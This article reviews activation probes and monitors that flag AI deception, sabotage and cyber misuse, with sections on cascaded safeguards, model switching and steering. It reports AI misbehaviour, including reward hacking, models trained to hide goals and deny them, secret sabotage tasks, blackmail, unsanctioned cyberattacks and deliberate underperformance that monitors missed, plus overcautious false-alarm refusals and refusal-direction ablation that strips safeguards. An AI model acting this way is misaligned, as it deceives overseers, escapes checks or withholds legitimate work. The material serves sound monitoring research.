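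A perfect AUROC means little here because fine-tuning leaves many kinds of traces. As a control, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish two versions of a model fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty. This probe scored 0.99 to 1.00, matching the one meant to separate honest from dishonest versions. A direction can therefore identify which model is running without containing any information about what that model is about to do.

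For the second candidate, Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using activations at the last token of an unsafe opening they had written for the model. Probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. When trained on one domain and tested on another, the probe did no better than this baseline in five of six pairings. Like the refund detector, it may have predicted mostly by recognising the domain.

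The last candidate was a set of emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B, tested in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the scene. To find out whether they could warn of blackmail, the team compared two versions of the scenario that had the same opening and then differed as little as possible. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the activations should be identical until the inputs differ, and they were. If only one version ends in blackmail, a high score during the shared opening can't have predicted which one. A later difference in scores may only reflect the new text the model has just processed.

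Steering with the emotion vectors also influenced the model, but the team then steered with directions for unrelated concepts, including cats, weather, sports and geography, and the results weakened the evidence that emotion has a specific effect on blackmail. This control is stricter than steering with a random direction because it shows the effect of steering with directions that represent a concept, whatever the concept is.

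These results cover one direction, one family of probes and one blackmail scenario, each on a single model. They don't rule out a signal that predicts acts, and 0.801 is well above chance. An alarm that detects risky situations, as McKenzie and colleagues designed theirs to do, can also help operators choose which conversations to examine more closely. But it is a poor reason to accuse an agent of sabotage or block a tool call, because most agents in a risky situation may be behaving well.

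### Would reading the output do as well?

A small experiment shows how an accurate probe can be redundant. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to evaluate arithmetic expressions and planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt showed this wrong number as the answer from a previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and was copying that number.

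A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because turning minuses into pluses makes the total bigger. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, close to chance. So the probe added almost nothing to reading the output and gave no early warning.

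The researcher then changed the checker to require written working, hoping the model would learn a disguised hack. It never did, and got better at arithmetic instead. The experiment used one tiny model and single training runs, so it can't show whether probes help with failures that are hidden in the output, but it does show why an AUROC needs a baseline. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, had also done about as well as the early deception probe. For the retailer, the refund ledger is a better check on claims about refunds than any probe, and a probe is more useful for claims that can't be checked against a record.

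### Obedience mistaken for honesty

Developers train many deception probes on models they have told to lie, which makes it hard to separate honesty from following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including both kinds from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual role as an assistant.

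In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. Six of the eight probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B, but a probe could score this well by detecting which prompt the model had been given. In the second test, both answers followed the same character prompt. The score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44. A probe from Cooney and colleagues, which uses the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, meaning it usually rated the true answer as more deceptive than the false one.

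The "Did you lie?" probe wasn't simply following the beliefs of the character the model was playing. The team tested it with characters who privately held a false belief but had no instruction to voice it, and it scored 0.99. The test addresses a possible objection that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working properly.

Another test showed that these probes had largely learned to detect compliance with instructions rather than honesty. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The same probe scored 0.14, and all but one of the others also scored below chance. The exception was a probe whose scores were backwards on other tests.

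To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions called for the wrong answer. Their new linear probe scored 0.98 when both answers were given under the same character prompt. It also passed the bracket test perfectly, as expected given that it was trained on that kind of conflict. Other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for known cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers were given under the same character prompt.

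*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related failure in a game where models had to answer falsely on some turns. Probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank the actual lies.

### Larger models and hidden goals

Deception probes tend to work better on more capable models, at least when a prompt tells the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues found this across 31 open models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. They then trained 13 reasoning models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, where 0.5 is chance. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

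Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they retained some ability to rank lies above honest replies, but their thresholds no longer separated the two well. When the team only prompted a model to hide the user's gender, with no fine-tuning, the first probe was already at chance while the second still worked well. Fine-tuning therefore probably explains the second probe's decline but not the first's.

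Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They trained several probes on these transcripts, including small neural networks that combine activations from many tokens and layers.

Their scoring method is designed to reduce the influence of the situation. After each step an agent takes, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and use the difference. Anything in the situation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

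In the main tests, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second one. Steps taken before an agent began the secret task counted as harmless, so an alarm that merely detected the secret instruction would have fired too early and scored worse. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. The team set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse.

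Another of their tests comes close to isolating the lie itself. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text had no basis for telling the false denial from the true one. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues.

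Even here, a simpler check performed about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this check and 0.908 for the probe. The probe had a clearer advantage in the sabotage tests.

For the eighth model, the probe's detection rate depended heavily on which user the prompt described. The model's developers trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. When the prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt described a free-tier user, it flagged 2% of the denials, no more than its false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-tier role the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so,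 the probe was working as designed, but an auditor who posed only as a free-tier user would not have detected the goal.

### Checks before acting on an alarm

- Hold out whole sources of data, and test on traffic from the setting where the alarm will run.
- Measure false alarms on harmless cases that share the failure's topic, tone and vocabulary. Set the threshold on the same unit that the alarm will judge, such as a whole reply.
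- Compare true and false answers to the same prompt, and include prompts where the true answer disobeys an instruction.
- For an alarm meant to give advance warning, use cases that share an opening and end differently. Compare its accuracy with always guessing the more common outcome.
- Run the cheap alternatives on the same cases: a text search, a look at the records, or a direct question to the model.
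- Train a probe on an irrelevant distinction. If it scores as well, the original score is weak evidence.
- Count how many known failures cross the actual threshold, in each role and context the model will have in use.

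## What happens when flagged requests are blocked or passed on?

Blocking a flagged exchange or passing it to a reviewer does not change the model, so the alarm only has to fire on the right cases often enough. Most large tests of these measures involve misuse by users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, so they are weaker evidence about alarms for deception by the model itself.

### Stopping an answer partway

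*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built to catch people who use its model, Beam, for cyberattacks. Beam runs as an agent, and a typical conversation in the team's data is about 19,000 tokens long and mixes the user's requests with Beam's reasoning, its commands and their results. Classifying the conversation only after it ended would be too late to stop any misuse in it.

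The probe therefore produces a score at every token. It takes the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at one layer, compresses them to 64, and passes those to a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. The summary matters because the same command, such as one that deletes files, can be routine in one conversation and sabotage in another. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

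Scoring single tokens requires labels finer than "this conversation is harmful". The team had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The model then classified each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. When an answer was unclear, the model could follow both branches, and the chunk received a label only if all the branches led to the same verdict. This produced about a million labelled chunks for training.

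Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained on chunk labels were much better at picking out harmful requests than otherwise identical probes trained on one label per conversation. On a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates below 10%, the chunk-trained probes scored about 0.90 and the others between 0.60 and 0.65. The probes with one label per conversation were slightly better at detecting harm somewhere in a conversation, but that is less useful for blocking. If Beam refuses a harmful request, the score has to fall again quickly, or the system will block the refusal.

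The team then set separate thresholds for requests and replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies have different ranges of scores. They adjusted both thresholds in tandem until the alarm flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. A conversation counts as flagged if even one chunk exceeds its threshold, because a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a long session.

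The server holds back each token until the probe has scored it. When the probe had its own graphics processor beside the four that ran Beam, this reduced output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

On held-out conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, which read the text of each chunk and what came before it, caught 72.7% with thresholds set in the same way. This gap overstates the probe's advantage because the thresholds limit false alarms per conversation, not per chunk, and the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. So the probe's main advantage is in finding where the harm is, which matters much more for stopping an answer partway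 than for reviewing accounts the next day.

The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. On single requests with no long conversation behind them, Kimi K3 and the two other text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates. A language model supplied the labels, so the 93.1% figure measures agreement with that model. Within harmful conversations, the team inspected chunks that the probe had flagged but the language model had labelled harmless, and many of them looked harmful.

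An alarm can also be correct but late. Among 2,828 harmful test conversations, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795 (28%). The other 168 conversations never triggered an alarm.

To estimate how much harm blocking would prevent, Alfano and colleagues used records of 15,507 attacks on Beam by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Beam had given harmful help in 1,282 of them, a success rate of 8.27%. When the team replayed these successes, the probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began to answer and 24 during the answer. Blocking the flagged requests would leave 87 successes, or 0.56% of all attacks. If stopping an answer partway prevents no harm, the rate would be 0.72%.

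These attacks were recorded without the probe in place, so the attacker had no chance to learn what it missed. The remaining successes were also spread across more kinds of harmful behaviour than the 0.56% figure suggests. Of the 88 kinds the attacks aimed at, 77 had at least one success before the team applied the probe, and 16 still did afterwards. Someone seeking one of those 16 may need only one success.

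### Why 5% isn't the rate on ordinary traffic

The 5% limit applies to the harmless conversations in the validation set, which were hard cases. They included defensive and dual-use security work, such as writing patches or scanning networks, which resembles an attack in vocabulary and often in method. A threshold that flags 5% of these should flag far fewer conversations about ordinary programming, so fewer than one harmless user in 20 should lose their session.

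With the thresholds unchanged, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the team's own test set and about 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%) from another dataset.

The lower figure doesn't apply everywhere either. In the team's test set, the probe flagged 2.5% of the harmless conversations from the synthetic attack campaign, 6.9% of those from deployment data and about 19% of those supplied by Gray Swan, although the last figure has a wide margin of error. Because the false positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the alarm, a company that tests other firms' security should expect many more interruptions than one that builds websites, even if both use the same model, probe and threshold.

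Even with a false-positive rate of 0.56%, only about one flag in seven would be correct if one session in 1,000 were harmful. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the same coding sessions, but it read whole sessions after they had finished and had its own thresholds for the task. A text monitor that reads only the probe's flagged sessions could probably dismiss most of the false alarms.

### Asking for a second check

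The simplest cascade needs two thresholds. In the rule that Kramár and colleagues tested on prompts to Gemini, s is the probe's score, τ₁ is the lower threshold and τ₂ the upper one:

- if s ≤ τ₁, let the prompt through;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask a language model and follow its verdict;
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, and setting them equal leaves every decision to the probe. Kramár and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and plotted the cost of each against its error. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The setting described earlier, with a second check on 8% of prompts, also made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. That setting should cost closer to a twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds.

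Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model raised the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate than the language model when the probe's score was extreme. As the checker, Flash did better than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the claim that a cascade can match a language model for much less money is safer than the claim that it beats one.

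Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this work. They describe what follows a high score only as "a misuse mitigation", which could mean a refusal or something milder.

Long inputs were the main obstacle. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. An attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, nearly as many as the plain averaging described earlier. One version of a probe that looks for the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a prompt with that many tokens nearly always contains a few that score high. For further tests, the team chose a probe that takes the peak of a weighted moving average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of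 the harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

A second check can't repair all of this. Let r be the share of deferred attacks that the language model recognises. The share of attacks that the cascade catches is then

P(s ≥ τ₂) + P(τ₁ < s < τ₂) · r

where both probabilities are for attacks. An attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. If 88% of attacks scored that low, the cascade could catch at most 12% of them, even with a perfect checker. The checker may also have trouble with long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the attacks in them.

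McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule in their cascade for high-stakes conversations. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent a fixed share nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. They used the median because the probe's scores weren't well calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the uncertain cases. When the cascade sent 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, it performed as well as that model did alone on all of them. Adding a probe to the best monitor, a prompted model with 70 billion parameters, didn't improve its peak accuracy but gave similar results with less computation.

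Before using this rule on live traffic, an operator would have to centre the band on a much higher score. Half the conversations in the test data were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only one live conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, and the conversations that score closest to it are the least worth checking.

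McKenzie and colleagues say that their probe, which has a 43% true positive rate at the strict threshold, shouldn't block anything by itself. But they argue that if a false alarm only triggers another check, the operator can accept a false positive rate of 20–40%, at which the probe catches far more.

Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, has no upper threshold at which the probe alone can block. Exchanges that its linear probe flags go to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is

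z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

where each z is a raw score, before the sigmoid. Suppose the system blocks when the total is above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the total is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. If the classifier gives it −2, the total is 0.20 and the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it pass.

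Counting both scores makes sense if the two monitors make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computing.

The team ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without controlling it. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if the probe blocked requests itself, but here most of its mistakes only use some extra computing. The 0.05% is the share of all exchanges refused, presumably including some correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate.

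Anthropic's test against attackers was also more demanding than a replay because the testers attacked the running system and could change their approach. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one method that drew detailed answers to most of the eight forbidden questions, but none that worked for all eight. Testers had found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the company's previous system, nearly four times the rate.

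OpenAI uses a longer cascade on traffic from its own staff and agents to look for misbehaviour by its models rather than by outside users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally people. The later layers begin to resemble causal follow-up, but they may establish what an agent did without explaining why a probe fired.

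### Handing the request to a weaker model

Instead of refusing flagged requests, several services now pass them to a less capable model, which can still help a legitimate user but is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* set out the company's current rules by subject. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding tool, Codex, in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers its specialist cyber models on the API, where the company cuts off developers' access instead.

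| Model | Flagged subject | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Dual-use biology; some work on building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The service refuses |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology; some work on building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
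| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 answers |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber (API) | Suspicious cyber activity | The user gets an error or temporarily loses access |

As a milder response, OpenAI also runs extra checks on some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology. These checks delay the answer, and users who don't want to wait can retry with a faster, less capable model.

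It isn't clear how many of these switches begin with an internal alarm. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect forbidden tasks and harmful outputs, and OpenAI refers to "classifier-based monitors". In these descriptions, neither company says whether the monitors use activations, text or both. Anthropic's published system for Sonnet 4.5 uses both, and its newer ones may well do the same. But complaints about mistaken switches are evidence about automated alarms in general, so they can't show whether probes make more or fewer mistakes than text classifiers.

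Many users have complained about false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch soon after Fable 5 came out, though the same question later got a normal answer. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers, points to dozens of GitHub reports from Codex users whose legitimate work set off the cyber monitor. These reports show that mistakes happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many affected users never complained.

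Anthropic knowingly accepted many of the mistakes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%, while the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Most of the original switches were therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

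That may still have been a reasonable decision under the rule given earlier, since a miss could be catastrophic and an answer from Opus 5 is a much smaller loss than no answer. How much smaller depends on how good the weaker model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results for Fable 5 on *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide to how much performance is lost by diverting requests.

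Users can allow for a weaker answer only if they know they have one. Fable 5 at first weakened its answers to flagged requests about building frontier AI without telling the user, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguards were responsible. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. A visible switch is fairer to users, and it lets those who know they were wrongly flagged report the false alarm, which is information the operator badly needs.

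Both companies also let some customers prove who they are. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science work, and OpenAI has one called Trusted Access for Cyber. Verification provides information that monitoring a single exchange cannot. A vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack could send the same request word for word. The model would compute the same activations for both, so no probe on those activations could tell them apart.

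Passing flagged requests to a weaker model is much less useful for the retailer's problem. Opus 4.8 knows less than Fable about making weapons, but it is no more likely to be right about whether Tuesday's refund went through.

### How blocking and review backfire

False alarms often do the most harm to the people doing the most valuable work near the forbidden subject. Anthropic warns that Fable isn't currently suitable for professional biology research or drug development. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it in cybersecurity and expected to keep blocking some harmless and borderline work. An average false alarm rate doesn't show how the refusals are spread across users. A rate of 0.05% could mean that every user has one exchange in 2,000 refused, or that most users have none refused and a few toxicologists can hardly use the product.

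One flag can also have effects beyond the exchange that caused it. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may never have typed the text that set them off. When a flag switches a conversation in the Claude apps to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and the same text may then trigger another switch because it is still in the conversation. In some categories the user pays for a refused request even if the model wrote nothing. OpenAI can suspend a whole organisation from its API over one person's suspicious activity if the organisation hasn't given each user an identifier. A false alarm can therefore do more harm than the loss of one answer, and an operator who counts only lost answers when setting the threshold will set it too low.

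Review works only as well as reviewers check the flagged replies. The retailer's alarm flags 142 replies out of 10,000, and 99 of them are honest. A reviewer who has just cleared six honest replies in a row may well clear the seventh without opening the ledger. If careful reviewers confirm 95% of the deceptive replies they see, they stop about 41 of the 43 that the alarm catches. If boredom lowers that rate to 60%, they stop about 26. The alarm's true positive rate is 43% in both cases, so its dashboard wouldn't show the drop.

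This argument rests on arithmetic and older work on control rooms, not on a finding about people who review probe flags. The cascades tested at Google and Anthropic used language models for the second check. Boredom doesn't affect these models, but they can miss the same problems as the model they check. An operator who relies on human reviewers could occasionally add known failures to the queue and measure how many the reviewers confirm.

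Users also change their behaviour. An attacker whose request is blocked, or visibly switched to another model, learns that one wording failed. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Anthropic's results were better but still include one serious weakness. Operators try to deter repeated attempts, for instance by acting against accounts with many flags, and Anthropic says it charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. Both measures also harm legitimate users whose work keeps setting off the alarm.

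Honest users adapt as well. Anthropic's help pages suggest editing a flagged message before trying again, and a security engineer who does this every day will soon learn which phrases to avoid. Harmless traffic then looks less like the harmless examples in the alarm's training data. As attackers and legitimate users both learn to word their requests to avoid triggering the alarm, flags become rarer, which may be mistaken for an improvement in the alarm.

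Finally, blocking a flagged request or passing it on doesn't fix whatever is wrong with the model. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber classifiers switched off, to see what it would attempt without them. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Classifiers may stop such actions in normal use, but they don't make the model less inclined to attempt them, so safety depends on the classifiers catching every serious case. But monitors can miss things. OpenAI's mostly failed to notice when the same model deliberately underperformed on safety research, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit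 Tasks*.

Misses are hard to count because blocking and review give information only about flagged cases. The retailer could check a random sample of the rest. Its 9,858 unflagged replies include 57 deceptive ones, so a check of 500 should find about three. If only one in 10,000 exchanges is a failure and the alarm catches 90% of failures, the operator would have to check about 100,000 unflagged exchanges to find one miss. Testing the alarm on failures created on purpose then takes less work, but it shows only how well the alarm catches the kinds of failure somebody has already thought of.

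## Does changing the flagged activations change the behaviour?

Blocking stops bad replies one at a time. An operator can instead edit the model's activations, hoping to prevent bad replies without retraining the model. Editing works well for some behaviours, such as refusing a request or choosing an output language. For correctness and made-up facts, which are closer to what most alarms look for, some edits help modestly and others make the failure more common.

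### Two edits and one assumption

Let h be the activation of one token at one layer, and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Because v has length 1, the ablation formula given earlier shortens to

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = −2 gives (1, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by the size of its component along v.

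The later layers compute the reply from h′, so either edit can change the reply only if those layers respond to movement along v. Training a probe, as described earlier, doesn't test whether they do.

Suppose two numbers in the retailer's assistant both go from 0 to 1 when the ledger lookup fails, and the later layers use only the second to determine whether the assistant guesses. A probe that puts all its weight on the first number, so that v = (1, 0), detects every failed lookup, but ablating v doesn't affect the guessing. The difference-of-means vector, (1, 1), detects failed lookups equally well, and ablating it sets both numbers to 0 and stops the guessing. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so many directions may separate the same two classes, and the later layers may use few of them.

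### Refusal, the classic success

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the best-known direction that does control behaviour, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-of-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions. They then tested these vectors on further instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added. Unlike in ordinary probe training, they therefore chose the direction partly for its effect on behaviour.

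They added the vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer, because later layers could otherwise write the same information back. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues warned that they didn't know what their refusal direction meant, and that it might represent harm or danger. A later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, suggests that steering along a refusal direction tends to make a model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. An operator who makes a model refuse more often therefore hasn't necessarily made it better at recognising harm.

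Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found several that work independently. They also found cones in which every direction controls refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Ablation had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused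 about 30–50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, the reasoning it writes before its answer disrupts simple steering of refusal.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction that is easy to read may have little effect on the output. They measure a concept by the total probability that the next token is a word that expresses it. For refusal, these words might be "cannot" and "won't". The total is r·p, where p lists the model's probabilities for the next token and r has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other word.

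A small push v changes the model's logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities, by about Jv. The matrix J records how strongly each logit responds to each number in h. The resulting change in the concept's probability is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here σₚ is a standard deviation and Corrₚ a correlation, both taken over the vocabulary with each word weighted by its probability. Suppose the retailer's assistant has written "Your refund is" and gives "pending" a probability of 20% and "complete" 80%. The retailer wants to make "pending" more likely.

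*Capacity*, σₚ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output. If the push raises the logit of "pending" by 1 and does not change the logit of "complete", capacity is 0.4. If it raises both by 1, capacity is zero, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

*Responsiveness*, σₚ(r), is how much room the concept's probability has to change in this context. If the concept's words have a total probability q, responsiveness equals √(q(1−q)). For "pending" it is 0.4. If "pending" had a probability of only 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.01. Responsiveness is also low when the concept is almost certain.

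*Alignment*, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures how strongly the push favours the right words. It is 1 if the push raises only "pending" and −1 if it raises only "complete".

In the favourable case, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. A push a tenth as large therefore raises the probability of "pending" by about 1.6 points, from 20% to 21.6%. With an alignment of −1, the same push lowers it by about as much.

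Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity came mostly from the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes, as one would expect if probes often put weight on numbers that later layers don't use.

The effect of steering depended as much on context as on the choice of direction. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. So steering mostly shifts probability among things the model might have written anyway. The direction that best promoted a concept in one text also kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

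One example used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", with a direction for "green". The final token had the highest capacity, but alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer that pushing at the final token had.

The main test added a difference-of-means vector near the end of each of 16,000 passages of web text, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity cut the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding the concept's direction made the concept's words less likely. A fixed steering vector might therefore make the retailer's assistant more cautious in one conversation and less cautious in another.

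Shafran and Geva used the same analysis to build probes that steer better. For each concept, they averaged the capacity calculation over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained a probe on only those. They scored steering on how well the output expressed the concept and how fluent it was. These "causal probes" beat ordinary ones by 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, they often did only about as well as difference-of-means vectors, which are much easier to compute and so are a sensible first choice for steering.

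Applying this to deception is harder because lies don't use distinctive words. "Your refund went through on Tuesday" has the same words whether or not it is true, so no word list r can pick out the false version.

### Good detectors that steer badly

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that worked perfectly as an alarm but made the failure worse when they steered with it. They asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the difference-of-means direction made the model admit ignorance less often and invent more answers.

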